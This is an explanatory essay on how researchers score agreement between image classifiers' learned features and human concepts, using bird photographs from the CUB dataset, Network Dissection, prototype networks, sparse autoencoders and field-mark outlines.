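# Human concepts as a target for explaining neural networks, and what agreement scores can show

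## Learned features, human concepts and the bird images used to compare them

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one category, such as a species of bird, from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute their answers using millions of numbers that no person chose. Researchers in explainable AI try to describe, in terms people can follow, how such a network reaches its answer. Many of their explanations use concepts that people already have names for, and researchers often grade an explanation by how closely it matches those concepts.

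A network might label a photograph "Cedar Waxwing", with the explanation that it recognised the bird by its yellow belly. A birdwatcher would find this reasonable, because belly colour helps distinguish the Cedar Waxwing from the most similar species, the Bohemian Waxwing. According to *Cedar Waxwing Similar Species Comparison*, a page of the Cornell Lab of Ornithology's online guide All About Birds, Cedars have yellowish bellies and Bohemians have grey ones. Bohemians are also cinnamon rather than white under the tail, and have a white wing bar that Cedars lack. Birders call such visible traits field marks.

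In *Less Is More*, Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues (2024) grouped the image regions that contributed to the answers of a network trained to name species. For the Cedar Waxwing, one group matched a human annotator's outline of the yellow belly. Another matched none of the outlined marks, and the researchers could connect it only with a remark in a bird guide that foraging waxwings perch at the tips of thin branches.

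The yellow-belly explanation is true of the network only if something inside the network responds to yellow bellies and the network's answer depends on that response. The fact that the bird has a yellow belly doesn't establish either condition.

### How a classifier comes to have features

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum. The output is the neuron's activation. The first layer takes in pixel values, each later layer takes in activations from earlier ones, and the last layer produces one score per species. Training usually starts from random weights. The training program runs labelled photographs through the network, measures the error in the scores, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this until the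 network does well on photographs it was not trained on.

Many neurons become selective during training, even though no one specifies what they should respond to. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) reviews the evidence and reports that early layers come to resemble the edge detectors engineers design, while some later units activate when things like wheels or grass are present. A pattern that a network responds to in this way is a learned feature. A feature may correspond to a single neuron or to a direction across many neurons. If we treat the activations as the coordinates of a point in space, moving the point in that direction can change many coordinates at once.

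Some researchers define "feature" more narrowly. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) reports a usage in which a feature is an abstract property of the input that the network uses to make its predictions, whether or not it fits human intuition. A safer definition doesn't require that the network use the property, since whether a network uses a given feature is usually the question in dispute.

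Species labels do not settle which features a network learns. Training pushes down a quantity called the loss,

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ),

where xᵢ is a photograph, yᵢ its species, f(xᵢ; θ) the network's scores under the weights θ, and ℓ the penalty for a wrong answer. There is no term for bellies. Two sets of weights that give the same scores have the same loss, whatever happens in the layers between. Kondapaneni and colleagues accept this about their own bird network in *Less Is More*: since it learned from class labels only, they write, "there is no guarantee" that its features line up with the experts'.

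Statisticians use the term "Rashomon effect" for cases where several models describe the same data equally well. One way such models can differ, according to *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), is that they use different evidence to make the same predictions.

In *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) trained two networks of the same design on altered bird photographs. They pasted a small pink square onto 70% of the first network's pictures of a sea duck, the Common Eider, so the square helped to predict the species. They pasted it onto half of the second network's pictures of every species, so it did not help to predict the species. Both networks scored about 34% on a test set in which every Common Eider carried the square. The researchers found a feature in the first network that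 responded to the square. They could not recover that feature at all from the second network's activations, although the two networks shared other features.

The researchers deliberately created that difference by giving the networks different pictures, but they also found differences they had not created. They compared two networks with different architectures and roughly equal accuracy, both trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs. One had a feature for hands lifting a barbell, while the other responded to weight plates and gym equipment instead. Comparing accuracy would not have revealed this difference or the one they created.

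### Attribution maps and sparse autoencoders

Researchers most often look inside a network with an attribution map, a heat map of the image regions that contributed to the network's output or to one of its features. Some methods compute the map from gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. Others alter parts of the image and record the effect. A single map for a whole decision tends to mix several features together, but a map for each neuron produces far too many. The kind of network used in *Less Is More* would produce about 8,000 for one photograph, so the paper's method condenses them to ten.

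Another limit is that heat maps show where a network responds much better than they show what it responds to, as Kondapaneni and colleagues observe in their paper on comparing networks. A bright patch over a waxwing's belly could be a response to yellow, to smooth unstreaked plumage, to the curve of the bird's underside, or to some mixture that has no name.

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt at the "what". Single neurons are awkward to interpret because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things, and one concept may involve many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the first network's activations as a few active features drawn from a large dictionary. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use a standard version. It turns a list of activations x into a much longer list z,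 and then rebuilds x from z:

z = ReLU(W₁(x − b₂) + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the offsets b₁ and b₂ to make ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁ small. The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises large entries in z, so most of them end up at zero. Each column of W₂ is a direction in the original network's activations and is therefore a candidate feature. In the bird experiment, the dictionary had 24,576 entries, 32 times the length of x.

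People name the dictionary entries afterwards, by looking at the image patches that activate each one most strongly. Other dictionaries are also possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns against thinking that a sparse autoencoder reveals "the" unique set of features.

### When a network part represents a concept

Suppose one of these methods finds a feature that looks like "yellow belly". To say that the network has this concept, we need an account of what having it would involve. Freiesleben characterizes concepts by what they do, and sets aside the philosophical dispute over what they are. A concept applies to some things and not to others, and having it lets one perform certain tasks. For example, a child who has the concept of addition can solve sums she has never seen.

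On this account, a concept is a human concept if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. "Yellow belly" qualifies, and so would a mark that only one waxwing specialist looks for, provided she can explain it to somebody. The set of human concepts also changes over time. Freiesleben points out that nobody had the concept of a smartphone a hundred years ago. A machine concept is a reusable pattern in a network's processing, and it need not match any human concept.

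Freiesleben then sets two conditions for a part of a model to represent a learned concept. The first, coactivation, is that the part is active when the model receives instances of the concept. The second, functional role, is that removing or manipulating the part takes away or changes the concept's role in the prediction. The part may be a neuron, a direction or some larger combination, and Freiesleben expects most representation to be approximate. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses the definition beyond images, in discussing sparse-autoencoder features in language models.

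A neuron can coactivate with a concept without having a functional role in the classification. In the last layer of a classifier, for example, the score for Cedar Waxwing is a weighted sum of the activations in the layer below. If the weight on a yellow-belly neuron is zero, the neuron can fire at every yellow belly in the collection without changing that score.

Information that can be read out of part of a network may have little effect on the network's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches, after training it to count objects. It tested whether information could be read out of a given part of the network and whether changing that part altered the answer. The summary token, which gathers information from the whole image, held readable information in the middle layers but influenced the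 output only in the final ones. Some parts that represented individual objects strongly affected the answer even though little could be read out of them. Readability is not quite the same as coactivation, but a feature that coactivates with a concept may likewise have little effect on the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) also distinguishes information that a system merely represents from information that its later computations use, and cites evidence of this difference in human vision.

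Testing a feature's functional role requires an intervention. Stevens and colleagues gave a classifier a photograph of a Blue Jay and found a dictionary entry that they interpreted as "blue feathers". They turned that entry down, rebuilt the activations, added back what the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct, and ran the rest of the network. The prediction changed to Clark's Nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. This is better evidence than a heat map because the prediction changed as we would expect if the entry represented blue feathers. However, we can't infer how often the entry matters from one hand-picked photograph. An equivalent test for the waxwing would be to turn down the yellow-belly feature and check whether the prediction moves towards Bohemian Waxwing.

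### Plausible and faithful explanations

The birdwatcher who accepted the yellow belly as an explanation was judging whether it made sense as birding. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates that judgement from whether the explanation is true of the network. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. It can be either one without the other. The paper describes a system in which a separate component, trained on explanations written by people, produces a text to go with each decision. These texts will tend to sound right, but nothing ensures that they reflect how the decision was made. Jacovi and Goldberg call a convincing but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst case, as when a judge relies on one to weigh a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

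Their paper is about language systems, but one of its rules also applies to the bird images. They argue that tests of faithfulness should not use answers supplied by people, because such answers reflect people's expectations of what the model should do. An agreement score, which measures how closely learned features match human concepts labelled in a dataset, relies on such answers. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that researchers often measure plausibility by how closely a model's highlights resemble human ones, and an agreement score does much the same for images. A high score may still be right about the network, but the evidence for that has to come from the network itself.

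There is no single agreed test of faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines it as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input, and proves that three accepted measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of the measures were designed for text but are easy to illustrate with a picture of a bird. Sufficiency measures whether the model's prediction holds when only the highlighted part of the bird remains, and comprehensiveness measures whether the prediction weakens when that part is removed.

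Suppose a network gives "Cedar Waxwing" a probability of 0.95 on the full photograph, 0.90 on the belly alone, and 0.93 on the photograph with the belly blanked out. The explanation "It was the belly" does well on sufficiency, because showing only the belly lowers the probability by just 0.05. It does badly on comprehensiveness, because blanking out the belly lowers the probability by just 0.02; the tail or the wing was evidently enough too. The relevant result depends on whether the explanation means that the belly was enough or that the network needed it.

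### Why birds

Much of this argument has relied on one collection of photographs, Caltech-UCSD Birds 200-2011, or CUB. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011) describes 11,788 images of 200 species, about 60 for most species, gathered from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, checked and labelled the images.

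| Label | What it records | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Species | One of 200 | Flickr search, filtered by several workers |
| Attributes | 312 yes-or-no traits in 28 groups, such as 15 possible belly colours | One worker per image |
| Body parts | The position and visibility of 15 parts, each marked as a point | Median of five workers per image |

The attribute labels are the least reliable of these. Each worker also gave a certainty score from 1 to 4. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) shows a photograph in which only the bird's head is visible, but the worker marked traits of the body and tail as present. Many later studies use a processed set of 112 attributes, with the same values for every image of a species. Caltech also warns on the dataset's page that its images overlap with ImageNet's, so a network first trained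 on ImageNet may already have trained on some of the test pictures.

Birds suit the question for reasons that Wah and colleagues partly foresaw. All 200 species share the same basic parts, so close relatives often differ in the colour, pattern or shape of a part, and people have words for those differences. Some pairs are hard even for expert birdwatchers to tell apart, so a network needs more than a rough outline to distinguish them. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026), which compares networks with recordings of where people look, uses CUB because it was already common in explanation research and because local differences between the classes draw people's gaze to similar places. Birders had also written down their field marks long before anyone wanted to compare them with a network's features, so those features can be checked against expert practice.

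CUB's labels do not always reach that standard. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) found that the most likely attributes of the Indigo Bunting and the Blue Grosbeak are identical in CUB, though birders separate the species by the grosbeak's bigger, heavier beak. The waxwings pose a similar problem, and for *Less Is More* the researchers had to go back to the bird guide and outline the field marks themselves on 300 photographs of five species. A network that tells such pairs apart must use something the CUB attributes leave out, which may or may not be what birders use.

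Researchers disagree about what an explanation of such a network should do. Some think it should use concepts people already have, because an explanation is useless if nobody can follow it. Others think it should report whatever the network uses, whether or not anyone has a word for it. A third group thinks people should learn the network's concepts when they are unfamiliar.

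## How agreement between features and human concepts is scored

All three positions depend partly on how well a network's features already match human concepts. To measure this with an agreement score, researchers need human labels for a concept in a set of pictures, a record of where a feature responds in the same pictures, and a rule for comparing the two. The same feature can score well under one rule and badly under another.

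### Overlap between two regions

Intersection over union, or IoU, compares two regions of a picture. If M is the set of pixels where the feature responds and L is the set that a person has labelled with the concept, then

IoU(M, L) = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|,

where the bars stand for the number of pixels in a set. Suppose an annotator outlines a waxwing's yellow belly, and the outline contains 2,000 pixels. A feature responds at 1,500 pixels, of which 1,000 lie inside the outline. Together the two regions cover 2,000 + 1,500 − 1,000 = 2,500 pixels, so the IoU is 1,000/2,500 = 0.4. The 500 pixels that spill outside the belly lower the score, and so do the 1,000 belly pixels that the feature misses.

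A feature's activation or attribution map has a graded value at every position. To turn the map into a region, researchers have to choose a threshold and keep only the pixels above it. The region shrinks as the threshold rises, so the IoU depends on the threshold they choose.

### Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) turned this comparison into a procedure for whole networks. The networks they examined are long out of date, but later scores still follow the same outline. They first merged five labelled image collections into one, called Broden, with 1,197 concepts ranging from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can have several. For example, a pixel on a black cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

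The units they scored were convolutional filters. A filter applies the same weights at every position in a picture, so it produces a grid of activations. For each unit, the procedure goes as follows:

1. Run every picture in Broden through the network and record the unit's activation at each position.
2. Set the unit's threshold so that only the top 0.5% of these activations exceed it.
3. Enlarge each grid to the size of its picture and mark the pixels above the threshold.
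4. For each concept, add up the overlap across the pictures and divide it by the combined union, Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|.
5. Label the unit with its highest-scoring concept, provided that the IoU is above 0.04.

A unit that passes the last step is called a "detector" for its concept. The researchers summarise a layer by counting the different concepts that have at least one detector.

The cut-off of 0.04 is so low partly because the threshold leaves each unit with a small region, about 0.5% of the picture area in the collection. If a concept covers 5% of the picture area, even a unit that responds only inside it can't score above 0.5/5 = 0.1. But the cut-off is lenient for a concept that covers no more area than the unit's region, since an overlap of about 8% of each region is enough to pass. Freiesleben concludes from his review that units supposed to represent a concept often coactivate with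 it only weakly. According to Bau and colleagues, a different cut-off would change how many units count as detectors, but not how the networks rank against each other.

A unit can be quite good at detecting that a concept is present in an image but poor at tracing its outline, which gives it a low IoU. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit with an IoU of only 0.09 for airplanes. Its peak activation still separated ImageNet pictures of airplanes from pictures of other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, where guessing would give 50%.

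That unit came from a network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, with no labels for the objects in them. The 512 units in its last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours, and sometimes several units matched the same concept. The settings differed slightly from those of 2017. The threshold kept the top 1% of activations, and another computer-vision model, rather than human annotators, marked where each of 1,825 concepts appeared.

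For the 2017 paper, the researchers also had people check the labels. Workers on Mechanical Turk looked at 15 pictures per unit, with the most strongly activating patches highlighted, and judged whether a phrase described most of the patches. The network was AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained in this case on scenes. In its last convolutional layer, 194 of the 256 units had a human-written description that raters accepted as valid. For those units, raters approved 71% of Network Dissection's labels and 91% of the human-written descriptions. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%.

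Bau and colleagues attribute the poor result in the first layer to Broden, which had too few suitable words for the simple patterns found there. They say that, in general, a unit that matches a human concept will score badly if the concept is missing from the collection. The method can also pick a word that is related but inexact. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a unit that a person described as "horizontal lines" and the method labelled "crosswalk".

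Another experiment tested whether single units are more likely to match concepts than other directions in a layer's activations. Bau and colleagues took the 256 activations f(x) of AlexNet's last convolutional layer and multiplied them by a random rotation matrix Q, so that each new coordinate was a mixture of the old ones. The rotation destroys no information. If g is the rest of the network, then g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x)), so undoing the rotation restores the original outputs. Yet the rotated coordinates matched 80% fewer concepts than the original units. Zhou and colleagues also retrained the upper layers on rotated activations. The network reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% after the same retraining without the rotation.

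This is good evidence that human concepts line up with individual neurons more often than with random directions. It also means that an agreement score can fall by four-fifths without any change in the network's outputs. The score depends on which coordinates the researchers choose, and it may miss a concept carried by a direction across many neurons.

None of the five steps tests whether the network's answers depend on a unit that has matched a concept. In 2020, Bau and colleagues tested this separately by switching units off. The four units whose removal most reduced accuracy at recognizing ski resorts had matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without them, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing would again give 50%.

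### Keypoint scores for prototype networks

CUB's body-part labels are points, so researchers can't use them to compute an IoU for a part. Instead, they check whether the point falls inside a small box. They mostly do this for prototype networks, which are classifiers designed to make their decisions easy to follow. Such a network learns prototypes, each meant to represent a recognisable piece of a picture. To classify a photograph, it finds the patch most similar to each prototype, then computes a weighted sum of the similarity scores for each species. The matching patches serve as the explanation, which makes sense to a reader only if each prototype picks out the same thing every time.

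In *PIP-Net*, Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) measure this with a score they call purity. For each prototype, they take the ten photographs most similar to it and cut out the matching patch of 32 by 32 pixels from each 224-by-224 picture. Purity is the share of the ten patches that contain the same body part. A prototype with a bird's eye in nine of its ten patches would have a purity of 0.9. The calculation counts left and right eyes as the same part (*Supplementary material for PIP-Net*, Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023).

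The best version of PIP-Net reached an average purity of 0.93 on test photographs, compared with 0.46 for ProtoPNet, the first network of this type, and 0.14 for ProtoTree, a later one. Some of that gap comes from the underlying image network, since PIP-Net scored 0.65 when built on a ResNet, the type the older methods used.

A prototype scores well if it consistently lands on the same body part, whatever that part looks like. A prototype that landed on the belly of every waxwing would score 1 whether or not it distinguished yellow from grey, the difference a birder cares about. A prototype for "anything bright blue" would score badly, although anybody could understand it. Nauta and colleagues suggest that prototypes like this, or ones for human skin or tree leaves, may explain why some of theirs had low purity. A prototype also doesn't have to help identify species to score well. The best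 version of PIP-Net had a purity of 0.60 before its training on CUB's species labels began. High average purity doesn't guarantee that users will be satisfied, either. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), which builds on PIP-Net, reports that users often find prototypes in its explanations that lack conceptual clarity.

Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, proposed two further scores. Their consistency score uses every test photograph of the species a prototype belongs to, and not just the ten best matches. On each photograph they centre a box of fixed size on the prototype's strongest response and list the body parts inside it. The prototype counts as consistent if some part appears in the box in at least a fraction μ of the photographs. The score is the share of prototypes that pass:

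S = (1/M) Σⱼ 1{maxᵢ aᵢⱼ ≥ μ}

Here M is the number of prototypes, aᵢⱼ is the fraction of photographs in which part i falls inside prototype j's box, and 1{…} equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If μ were 0.8 and a species had 30 test photographs, a prototype would need the same part inside its box in at least 24 of them. A prototype with 23 would score 0, the same as one whose position on the bird varied widely. A larger box makes the test easier to pass because it covers more parts.

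To measure stability, the researchers add slight noise to each photograph, either random or designed to disturb the prototype's response, and check whether the list of parts in the box stays the same. The stability score is the proportion of photographs on which the list doesn't change, averaged over the prototypes. A prototype can count as perfectly stable even if its box contains no parts. For example, if it responds to the same patch of sky with and without the noise, the list is empty both times and so hasn't changed.

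Both scores use the peak of a prototype's heat map as the location it responded to. Huang and colleagues warn that this location may be wrong, since a network's deeper layers are not guaranteed to preserve where things were in the picture. They redesigned the network to reduce the problem. Later researchers have used the two scores to rank methods. For instance, *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) reports consistency scores up to 9.4% better than those of earlier work.

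### Scoring against birders' field marks

Body-part labels such as "belly" are too coarse to tell the two waxwing species apart, because both have the same parts. In *Less Is More*, Kondapaneni and colleagues therefore scored a network's features against field marks. They picked five species that people often misidentify, according to the nature-recording site iNaturalist, and took two to four marks for each from All About Birds. The network, a ResNet-34 trained on CUB, classified about 82% of the test photographs correctly across all 200 species.

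| Species | Field marks outlined | Network's accuracy on the species |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar Waxwing | Yellow belly; white undertail | 100% |
| Bohemian Waxwing | Grey belly; red undertail; white wing stripes | 89.4% |
| Song Sparrow | Reddish-brown striped head; stripes that meet on the chest; whitish moustache stripe | 77.3% |
| White-crowned Sparrow | Black-striped head; brown-striped head (juvenile); orange-pink bill; peaked head | 100% |
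| White-throated Sparrow | Black-striped head; brown-striped head (juvenile); white throat patch; yellow eye spot | 93.3% |

A freelance annotator, hired for $125, outlined the marks on 60 photographs of each species, 300 in all, following instructions that the researchers had written from the expert knowledge in the guide. The annotator was told not to guess at marks that weren't clearly visible, and the researchers reviewed every image. They tested no algorithms during this process, so the results could not influence the outlines.

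To get the network's side of the comparison, they started with Concept Relevance Propagation, an existing method that makes a separate attribution map for each neuron by tracing only the contribution that passes through it. They kept the maps of the 300 neurons that contributed most to a species on average. They then condensed these with a technique called non-negative matrix factorisation. If the 300 maps form the rows of a matrix A, with a column for each pixel, the technique looks for two smaller matrices without negative entries such that

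A ≈ WH,

where H has ten rows. Each row of H, arranged as a picture again, is one of the ten condensed maps, and each of the original 300 is roughly a weighted sum of them. The researchers settled on ten because people can take in only a few items at once. For most species the match with the field marks went on improving up to 25 maps and then got worse.

The score for one field mark f on one photograph x is the best IoU that any map achieves:

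Q(x) = max IoU(a > t, V(x)), taken over all maps a in the explanation

V(x) is the annotator's outline of the mark, and a > t is the region where map a exceeds the threshold t. The researchers average Q over the photographs of the species. Their formula uses the best threshold, but in practice they chose one for each method and species by trying several values on photographs they had set aside.

Because only the best map counts, adding maps to a set can never lower its score at a given threshold. The full set of 300 scored highest on average, which Kondapaneni and colleagues call unsurprising because it had the most chances of a match. Some of its matches were probably due to luck. Their ten condensed maps came second, ahead of several older methods that produce a map for each layer. All the averages were low, at around 0.3 or less.

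It is fairer to compare the ten condensed maps with the maps of the ten most relevant neurons, which scored much worse for every species and every mark. Those neurons tended to highlight the same thing repeatedly, whereas the condensed maps covered more of the bird. So condensing does seem to help, at least if the aim is to match a birder's list with few maps. On the Cedar Waxwing's yellow belly, the ten condensed maps even scored better than the 300, which is possible because a condensed map is a blend rather than a member of the larger set.

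All these methods were describing the same network, so if a mark scores poorly under every one of them, the network may be part of the reason, as well as the methods. The Cedar Waxwing's white undertail scored poorly under all of them, and Kondapaneni and colleagues infer that the network doesn't detect it at all. If so, the network identified every Cedar Waxwing in the test set without one of the two marks they had outlined. But they also suggest, for low-scoring marks in general, that the network may always encode the mark together with something else, which would lower the IoU too.

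### Features that matched no field mark

The researchers wanted to describe species as well as single photographs. They grouped the condensed maps from all the photographs of a species by which neurons' maps they resembled, so that a wing stripe would end up in the same group whether the bird faced left or right. For each species, one or two groups aligned relatively well with an outlined mark, though the scores could still be low. One such group matched the Bohemian Waxwing's white wing stripes, but the scale on the chart of average IoU for that species stops at about 0.16. The scores are low partly because the network had a separate map for each of the two stripes, which the annotator had outlined as a single mark.

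Other groups matched none of the outlines. When the researchers inspected these groups closely, they were surprised to find some of them described in All About Birds. For a White-throated Sparrow group, they quote the guide's "two white wingbars on rich reddish brown wings". For the unmatched Cedar Waxwing group, they had only the remark about thin branches.

I don't think these two matches deserve equal weight.

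The wing bars are part of the bird, so an annotator could outline them on new photographs and compute the IoU. The guide's remark about branches describes what waxwings do when they reach for fruit. It would fit a group of maps that highlighted twigs or berries as well as one that highlighted the bird's feet or posture. In their figure, Kondapaneni and colleagues label the group only "Unmatched" and don't name a corresponding part of the bird. They note in an appendix that the condensed maps sometimes fall very strongly on the background. If that happened here, the branch was contributing to the network's answer. A branch may be a useful clue in this collection of photographs, but it isn't a field mark, even though branches appear in the guide.

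It also matters when the concept was chosen. The annotator outlined the marks before the comparison, so any of them could have failed to match, as the white undertail did. The researchers looked for the sentence about branches after they had seen the group, in a guide that covers behaviour as well as plumage. With that much text to choose from, it is hard to name a group that no sentence would fit. They could have tested the idea by writing down what the group showed, having someone outline it on new photographs, and scoring new maps against those outlines.

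Kondapaneni and colleagues think people can interpret explanations only if they match the features people use, but they acknowledge a more basic limitation, which is that the network may not use human concepts at all. A method can therefore score badly either because its maps misrepresent the network or because the network relies on something else. Suppose a network recognised Cedar Waxwings entirely by their perches. A method that correctly highlighted the twigs would score close to zero on the yellow belly, while a method that wrongly highlighted the belly would score much higher.

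## The case for explaining networks in concepts people already have

A birdwatcher who gets the answer "Cedar Waxwing" from a network wants to know whether to believe it. If the explanation is "yellow belly", she can look at the photograph, and if the belly is grey she has caught a mistake. She can't do anything with "entry 9,114 of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary", even if that entry is exactly what the network relied on. People who want explanations to use familiar concepts start from this difference, because users can check, dispute or correct a decision only in terms they understand.

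The right terms for an explanation depend on the reader. *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) gives the example of "intraepithelial", which may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but gibberish to a patient.

Familiar concepts also let users correct a model's predictions. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts labelled concepts and then uses them to predict a bird's species. In the example, the model misses the stripes on a sparrow's chest and gives the wrong species. When the user switches "striped chest" on, the answer changes to the right one. She can do this without knowing anything about neural networks, as long as she can recognise a striped chest.

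Using concepts people already have also makes explanation methods easier to test. The most direct test is to try an explanation on people, but then researchers have to recruit new participants whenever they change the method. Once someone has labelled the concepts in a set of pictures, a computer can score any number of methods against the same labels. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, use labels this way as a "scalable proxy for human judgment", without running user studies.

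The labels reflect the judgement of the people who supplied them, who may have little in common with the reader. Marconato and colleagues point out that a general collection of labels may lack a concept that an expert needs, or may give a concept a familiar name when the expert would use a different one. They suggest training on general labels first, then adjusting the result with a few labels from the person who will use it.

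### When a machine variable matches a human concept

An explanation in familiar words is useful only if the words keep their usual meaning. Marconato and colleagues turn this requirement into a formal test, which they describe as a game of transferring names.

Suppose a person has a set of knobs, one for each concept she understands. One knob makes a bird's belly yellower, and another makes its wing bar whiter. While she turns them, she watches the variables inside the machine. If one variable follows the belly knob in a way she can anticipate, she can call it "belly colour". In symbols, a machine variable Mⱼ matches a concept if

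Mⱼ = μⱼ(G_π(j), Nⱼ),

where G_π(j) is the single concept that the variable follows, μⱼ is the function that connects them, and Nⱼ is independent noise. The match has to meet two conditions:

1. As long as that concept stays fixed, Mⱼ doesn't change, even if someone forces the other concepts to change.
2. As the concept increases, Mⱼ on average always rises or always falls.

To see how a variable can fail the first condition, let b be the yellowness of a waxwing's belly and w the whiteness of its wing bar, each from 0 to 1. An ideal Cedar Waxwing has b = 1 and w = 0, and an ideal Bohemian has b = 0 and w = 1. Suppose a network has learned the variable m = b − w. It equals 1 for an ideal Cedar and −1 for an ideal Bohemian, so it separates the species well, and nothing in training discourages it. A researcher looks at the pictures with the highest values of m, sees yellow bellies, and names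 the variable "yellow belly".

If someone then edits the wing bar out of a picture of a Bohemian, m rises from −1 to 0. Interpreted by its name, this change means the belly has become yellower, but it is as grey as before. Yet m agrees perfectly with the belly labels on unedited pictures of these two species. This is why Marconato and colleagues consider accuracy against labels insufficient. They describe a similar failure in which a variable called "red" also activates on a few blue objects, so the explanation for a blue object depends on its being red.

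The variable |b − ½| fails the second condition instead. It depends on the belly alone, but has the same value for the yellowest belly and the greyest.

Ordinary photographs rarely differ in just one attribute, so Klotz and colleagues made pairs of synthetic bird pictures that do, such as whether the belly is solid or striped. They checked whether the features matched to that labelled attribute turned on or off as they should.

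Marconato and colleagues don't think a network has to pass such a strict test. People communicate well enough without agreeing exactly on what their words mean, so an approximate match will often do. The match also only needs to hold for concepts that come up in the explanations. In a waxwing classifier, the variable for "belly colour" has to behave properly between yellow and grey, but not for purple. Several concepts can also share a group of variables if they belong together, as the two coordinates of an object's position do.

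An explanation can match a person's concepts perfectly without being faithful to the network. Marconato and colleagues define matching as a relation between a person's concept and the concept in the explanation, so a match doesn't show that the network uses that concept. Anyone who wants familiar explanations to be faithful therefore needs some reason to expect familiar concepts inside the network.

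### Do networks converge on human categories?

The usual argument is that people and networks learn from the same visible world, often for the same purposes, so categories useful to one should be useful to the other. The argument can be more specific for birds. Similar species differ in parts that people have names for, which is some reason to expect an accurate network to respond to those parts. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed in 2024, is a bolder version of the argument. It predicts that different networks' internal representations grow more alike as the networks get larger.

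Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, examined what networks have in common. They ran 162 vision networks on 22,248 pictures of 1,854 kinds of object. For each network, they recorded how similar its activations were for every pair of pictures. They then broke each table of similarities S into 50 dimensions, by finding a matrix W without negative entries such that

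S ≈ WWᵀ.

Each column of W is a dimension, and its entries show how strongly each picture belongs to it. One dimension might have high values for animals and another for shiny things. The researchers matched dimensions between every pair of networks and scored each one on how consistently it reappeared. The highest score was 0.54, on a scale where 0 means no more overlap than chance and 1 means that every other network has the same dimension.

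People then looked at the top 64 pictures for each of 1,059 representative dimensions and judged what the pictures shared. They found no common theme in 78% of the dimensions most specific to one network, compared with 4% of the most widely shared ones. They thought 80% of the most widely shared dimensions reflected a kind of object or idea, whether or not the pictures also looked alike. Networks with more of the shared dimensions were better at predicting which of three pictures people would pick as the odd one out (r = 0.76).

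This is the best evidence for convergence so far. If many networks have a feature, people can probably name it. The training task also seems to matter, since among networks with the same design and training pictures, those trained to classify objects or scenes had the most widely shared dimensions. However, as the researchers acknowledge, the networks in the study were trained on tasks that people find useful, so the choice of networks may explain part of the convergence. That limitation is less serious for bird classifiers, because people chose their task too.

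The dimensions that networks don't share are a more serious problem, because removing one of them damaged the reconstruction of a network's similarities between pictures about as much as removing a shared one. An explanation that left out everything people can't name would therefore leave out a lot of the network. These dimensions may shape the similarities without affecting the network's answers, which would weaken this objection, but the experiment didn't measure effects on the answers.

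Even the features that people can name may differ from human concepts more than they seem to. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) compared 4.7 million human odd-one-out choices with 20 million simulated choices from VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. Each simulated choice paired the two pictures with the most similar activations and treated the third as the odd one out. The researchers derived 68 dimensions from the human choices and 70 from the network's.

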